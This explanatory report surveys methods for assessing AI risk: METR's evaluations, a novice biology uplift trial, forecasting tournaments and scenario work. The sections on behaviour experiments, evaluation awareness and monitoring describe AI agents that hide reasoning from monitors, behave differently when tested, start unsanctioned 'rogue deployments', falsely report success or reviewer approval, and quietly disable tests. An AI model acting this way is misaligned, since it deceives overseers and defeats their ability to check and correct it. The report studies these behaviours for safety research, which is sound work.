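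METR tried a more direct comparison in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot assessment of the misalignment risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An assessor who sees several companies can notice a shared weakness that each might miss in its own records. One round cannot show improvement, but repeating the assessment with the same method would let researchers look for it.

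A company that writes many safety reports will not necessarily act on them. David Robinson led the writing of the reports that OpenAI published with its major releases, then resigned in October 2026. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that the industry needs to change its culture as well as its rules. Robinson saw how a developer produced its assessments, but this is the view of one former employee, and it concerns care more than foresight.

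### Harms that no report owns

Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and innovation at Arizona State University, uses the term "orphan risks" for risks that are hard to measure and easy to overlook, so organisations tend to leave them unmanaged. Examples include loss of trust, damage to people's independence and unfair effects on particular groups. Even a familiar risk can be an orphan risk if nobody has the job of assessing it.

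Before April 2025, almost nobody at OpenAI was responsible for the risk of sycophancy. Some of its researchers studied the problem, and testers sensed that something was wrong with the April update, but the company had no release check that could turn those concerns into a decision. It needed someone with responsibility for sycophancy and the authority to delay the update; adding another catastrophic risk to its list would not have helped.

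Anthropic limits its risk reports to a few catastrophic threats and says that other teams deal with other harms. For example, it has a research group that studies AI's effects on jobs, and it has rules against many kinds of misuse. Focusing on the worst outcomes is defensible, because a report that covered everything could bury the dangers that matter most. But Anthropic gives no overall rating to job losses or emotional dependence in these reports, so when new evidence about them appears, it has no earlier rating to correct, as it did for biological weapons.

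## How long-term risks from advanced AI are studied

AI developers' risk reports rely on methods that governments, universities and independent groups use too. Researchers test individual steps that might lead to a catastrophe, study smaller failures or ask people how likely a catastrophe is. The methods differ in how soon events can show that a conclusion was wrong.

| Method | What it can show | How soon reality can correct it | Main blind spot |
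|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Which steps a catastrophe would require | Months for one step, perhaps never for the whole path | Paths nobody has thought of |
| Capability evaluation | Whether a model can do a task | Days to months, once people use the model for real work | Differences between test tasks and real ones |
| Experiments on model behaviour | What a model does in a chosen situation | Months, if similar cases appear in use | Models that recognise a test |
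| Uplift study | How much AI helps people do something | During the study, but only for the models in it | Newer models and more skilled users |
| Monitoring of real use | How often a problem occurs | Almost at once, but only after people start using the model | Problems the monitor does not look for |
| Expert forecasting | What informed people expect | Months to decades | Questions nobody has asked |
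| Structured scenarios | How several developments might combine | Months for the first events, years for the last | Events the writers did not imagine |

### Threat models and capability evaluations

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, and by which steps. Researchers start from an outcome such as an engineered epidemic and work backwards, listing what somebody would need to know, make or obtain at each stage. They then look for the hardest steps, because AI adds most to the risk if it makes those easier.

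For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR studied what AI agents at four companies could do, whether their aims matched their developers' and how well the companies monitored them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. That would be only an early step towards a catastrophe, and "plausibly" is not an estimate of how likely it is. Once someone has identified this step, a company can check for it, for instance by trying to account for every agent running on its computers.

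Capability evaluations test whether a model can complete a particular step. Testers choose tasks, give the model tools and time, and compare its results with a threshold or with people's results. METR often reports a time horizon, which measures task difficulty by how long the tasks take people. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a model with an 80% time horizon of one hour as one that succeeds, on average, at 80% of tasks that take a person an hour.

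A high benchmark score can exaggerate how useful a model is. In the popular benchmark SWE-bench Verified, models fix faults in real software and automated tests check the results. A March 2026 study, reported in METR's *Notes*, found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. If that proportion held for a model that passes 80% of the tests, only about 40% of its attempts would be good enough to use. The same model might do better with human feedback, so a single score can also understate what a determined user could achieve.

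### Experiments on model behaviour

A model may be able to do something dangerous but never do it. To study what it tends to do, researchers put it in a situation where misbehaviour would help it complete a task, repeat the test many times and count how often it misbehaves. They can then change one detail, or train the model further, and count again.

One such experiment concerned a safeguard that depends on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The safeguard would fail if the model could fully control how that reasoning looked. METR researchers gave four models a small amount of training in following instructions about how to write their reasoning, then tested them on different tasks. The models' average success rate at controlling their reasoning rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, but it tripled after a small change, and a developer might make a similar change by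 accident while training a model for something else.

Experiments like these can miss rare behaviour, just as drug trials can miss rare side effects. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 sessions will probably not include a case, while ten million sessions of ordinary use would include about 1,000. Testers can run more sessions, or they can choose situations that make the behaviour more likely if they have some idea of what those situations are.

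### Models that recognise a test

Test results can also mislead researchers if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, which is called evaluation awareness. In November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. According to METR's summary, recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often by noticing that an environment looks fake or that a task is a trap.

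Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model recognises the test, although recognition does not prove that the model will change its behaviour. Apollo Research concluded that its tests of Claude 4.6 could not give reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could make results improve from one assessment to the next even if behaviour in real use does not. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of the situations it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 75% of tests, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 95% of tests, they will measure 0.2%. The developer could report a fivefold improvement, although both models misbehave equally often in real use.

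A model that wrongly believes nothing is at stake may also behave worse than it would if it knew the truth. In the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, and the models broke into real systems. Researchers can look for both effects by adding or removing signs that a situation is artificial, or by building tests from records of real work.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

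AI models have outperformed experts on some written biology tests, which raises the fear that they could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. An uplift study tests this kind of claim by giving AI to randomly chosen people and comparing their results with those of people without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who judged the samples did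 not know which group each came from.

The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed the cell task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell task, among people who attended regularly | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five without AI and four with it, which is too few to rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

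The partial results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The researchers tracked 22 smaller steps across four of the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis designed after they had seen the data, they combined all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

The trial also corrected a threat model. Experts had known what the steps were but misjudged which ones would stop a beginner. People had expected the cell task to be difficult because it depends on skills that scientists usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners managed it without AI. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder than expected. The AI models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task.

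Participants' opinions were a poor substitute for the measurements. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and split the process into separate tasks. On the other hand, AI models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025, and people have become better at using them. An uplift study provides real evidence, but developers have usually released more capable models by the time it is published.

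### Monitoring real use

Monitoring avoids artificial situations by studying real use. Researchers collect records of people using AI, search them, usually with another model, for signs of a problem, and estimate how often the problem occurs.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In about 2% of sessions an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it evaded monitoring. Some agents added code to a project without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Others reasoned that they should not disable a test, then quietly disabled it.

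A rate of 2% gives about 170 sessions for each behaviour, enough for a fairly precise estimate if the sessions are typical. But monitoring starts only once people are using a model, which is too late if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. It also reveals little about abilities that nobody has tried to use yet, and a model good at evading monitors will be under-represented in the results.

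Of these methods, monitoring perhaps has the best chance of revealing a harm nobody has listed, provided somebody reads some records without a fixed list of problems in mind. An automated search for ten known kinds of misconduct will become very good at finding those ten but is likely to miss other kinds.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers can study catastrophes that no laboratory could test by asking forecasters how likely they are. They write questions with clear rules for deciding the answer, collect probabilities, often let the forecasters discuss them, and score them once the outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduced the results of the largest such exercise on threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants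 were specialists in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and others were "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other.

The institute later scored the 38 questions whose answers were known. Four concerned AI's performance on specific tests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened.

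| AI test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, questions from many academic subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI, superforecasters more than specialists, but they did not underestimate technology in general. For example, both overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and specialists expected 0.60 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million.

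Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, though there was still no sign that it beat the trend rule. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not occur, and neither would predict an unprecedented catastrophe.

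### Short-term accuracy and long-term catastrophe

In the tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions about the next three years and beliefs about various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero. If the more accurate forecasters had tended to agree about these risks, governments would have had a reason to listen to them.

The test could easily have missed a weak correlation. Even with scores for all 169 people, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value was about 0.2 or more. Scores from 38 questions also depend a good deal on luck, which makes weak correlations harder to detect. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, the research group Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

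These comparisons show what accurate forecasters believe about the long term, but not whether they are right. Nobody can measure that until much later, and perhaps not even then. If no catastrophe occurs by 2100, that will barely help to show whether 1% or 5% was the more reasonable forecast.

Before the results of the biology trial were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of beginners would complete the three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

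| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters made the most accurate forecasts about the laboratory trial, and the virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate. But in both exercises superforecasters expected less from AI than the specialists did, which made them less accurate about the AI tests and more accurate about the laboratory. A group that usually gives low estimates will look skilful whenever the effect turns out to be small, so one trial cannot show whether the superforecasters were skilful or just tend to expect little change.

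Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3% for everyone and 0.18% for the 15 people who had forecast the trial best. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, but this doesn't necessarily mean they became more accurate, because they had also seen each other's forecasts, as in a Delphi survey.

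The survey produced a rough estimate for one link in the threat model. When the forecasters were asked to imagine a repeat in which AI raised beginners' success from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. They apparently thought that laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs LEAP, a three-year survey that repeatedly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would have an 80% time horizon of eight hours, meaning it could complete tasks that take a person eight hours with 80% reliability. The median superforecaster chose 2028 and the public 2037. The superforecasters' earlier date may mean they learned from underestimating AI in 2022, but it is their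 answer to only one question. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that when experts and superforecasters disagree, experts still tend to expect more progress.

LEAP's repeated rounds could eventually show whether the same people become more accurate with practice. They also give outsiders a chance to find mistakes. According to a discussion of LEAP's launch, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after a reader criticised how it presented a question that involved predicting other people's judgements.

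### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI greatly accelerates AI research, every other risk could arrive sooner, and assessors would have less time to study each model. In a pilot survey published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029 (METR, 2025).

The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in algorithms. If developers double the computing power and their algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold. A threefold acceleration would mean effective compute growing as much in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

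The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Assuming that AI had first beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, their estimates were 20.5% and 18%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether AI would become that capable, which researchers can test.

METR spent about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, based on progress on well-specified tasks. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

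METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and thought that AI probably explained most of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR roughly estimated AI's share at 80%. On that figure, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in early 2026, had estimated that AI made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

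These results do not show whether the forecasts from 2025 were right. The forecasts were about a threefold acceleration, while METR found roughly a twofold one, at a single company, on a different measure and against a different baseline. The forecasts also run until 2029. But a doubling by October 2026 makes the 8% estimate look low and fits the tournament's record of people underestimating AI progress.

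METR's figure could be too high. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look faster. Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive. If AI makes 40% of a job 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes only 1.6 times as fast. When METR (2026) surveyed people about AI at work, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew people had overestimated such gains before.

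Outsiders cannot check most of METR's evidence, because Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster. This puts public forecasters at a disadvantage. The models behind much of the measured acceleration were unreleased, so anyone who followed only public releases could reasonably have concluded that the pace had hardly changed.

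### Structured scenarios

A structured scenario describes a sequence of events in enough detail for readers to compare it with what later happens. The writers choose a starting point and a milestone, estimate how long each stage will take, and work out how governments, companies and AI systems might react. *AI 2027*, a well-known example, describes AI systems taking over more and more of AI research.

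Its timeline forecast extends the trend in METR's time horizons. The forecasters gave a range for each uncertain quantity, and a computer simulation combined the ranges into a spread of possible dates. Those dates depend heavily on a few of the quantities. Suppose AI can now do four-hour tasks and the milestone is 160-hour tasks, about a month of work. The time horizon must then double 5.3 times, which takes 1.8 years if it doubles every four months and 3.5 years if it doubles every eight.

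In thezvi's judgement, the acceleration METR found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the one in the *AI 2027* scenario. That is some evidence for the scenario's early stages but little evidence about its later ones, which concern how people and AI systems would behave in situations that have never arisen. Each added event also makes the whole scenario less likely. If each of ten events has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%.

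People can also act out a scenario. In March 2026, METR researchers spent two hours pretending to have AI that could complete tasks of about 200 hours. This kind of exercise may reveal practical problems that a formula leaves out, such as what staff would do all day, but it is limited by what the players can imagine the AI doing.

### Successive international reports

The International AI Safety Report is one of two series of reports that collect what these methods have found. Led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and supported by about 30 governments, it appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. Both editions covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control over AI. The second added a section on human autonomy, including people's dependence on AI companions. It had no separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright or the environment, because its editors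 had narrowed it to emerging risks from the most capable AI. The number of risks listed therefore does not show how worried experts were or how well they anticipated harms.

The second series sets priorities for research. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues' *Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people in April 2025. It divided technical work on AI safety into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The third area included helping society withstand AI failures.

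When researchers met in Singapore again in May 2026, they made this topic a fourth area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also wrote a companion report on AI agents, which companies had started using much more widely. Their other priorities included cyberattacks, sexual images made without consent, psychological harm to vulnerable users, powerful models that anyone can download and modify, and evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested.

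Most of these changes followed incidents. Anthropic had reported largely automated cyberattacks using its model in 2025, and chatbots had played a part in suicides. The researchers were learning from experience, but mainly about harms that had already begun. However, they also called for quick, broad checks for unknown risks before each release, which are among the few measures in either series aimed directly at harms that nobody has listed.

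### Effects on society and more capable models

Researchers can randomly assign AI access to 77 people in a trial, but they cannot do this with whole economies. Effects on jobs, politics or international conflict depend on how millions of people respond, and some may appear only once most people use AI. Forecasters disagree widely about these effects. In METR's pilot survey, experts gave a median chance of over 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. The gap did not close when both groups assumed that AI progress had accelerated threefold or tenfold, so measuring that acceleration better would not resolve the disagreement.

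Researchers also don't know how far a result from one model applies to the next. If a weak model fails to hide its misbehaviour, they may conclude that their monitoring works. A more capable model with the same aims could pass the same tests because it is better at recognising them. Researchers can partly check for this by applying a method to several generations of models and trying to predict each result from the earlier ones. This can reveal a trend but may not warn of an ability that appears suddenly.

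### Acting before the evidence is strong

The International AI Safety Report says governments face an "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to prevent the harm.

People who favour early action point out that AI can change faster than researchers can study it. The biology trial took eight weeks and its results were published six months later, by which time developers had released better models. Conclusive evidence of a catastrophic risk might come only from the catastrophe itself. Collingridge's dilemma is another reason not to wait. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call.

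Others, including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Donald Trump, disagreed. The general case for waiting is that early rules can delay useful products and may address the wrong danger. The forecasters in the biology study expected about five times as many successes with AI as there were, so a government relying on them would have overestimated how much mid-2025 models helped beginners. Biologists' early fears about recombinant DNA also turned out to be largely exaggerated.

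People overestimated AI's help in the laboratory but underestimated its progress in mathematics, so the forecasting record does not consistently support either side. This favours early measures that are inexpensive and easy to reverse, such as monitoring, incident reporting and repeated trials. Governments could make more expensive measures depend on a result chosen in advance, for instance if a quarter of beginners succeed with AI when the biology trial is repeated. They would still need a temporary rule for the months between a model's release and the end of the trial.
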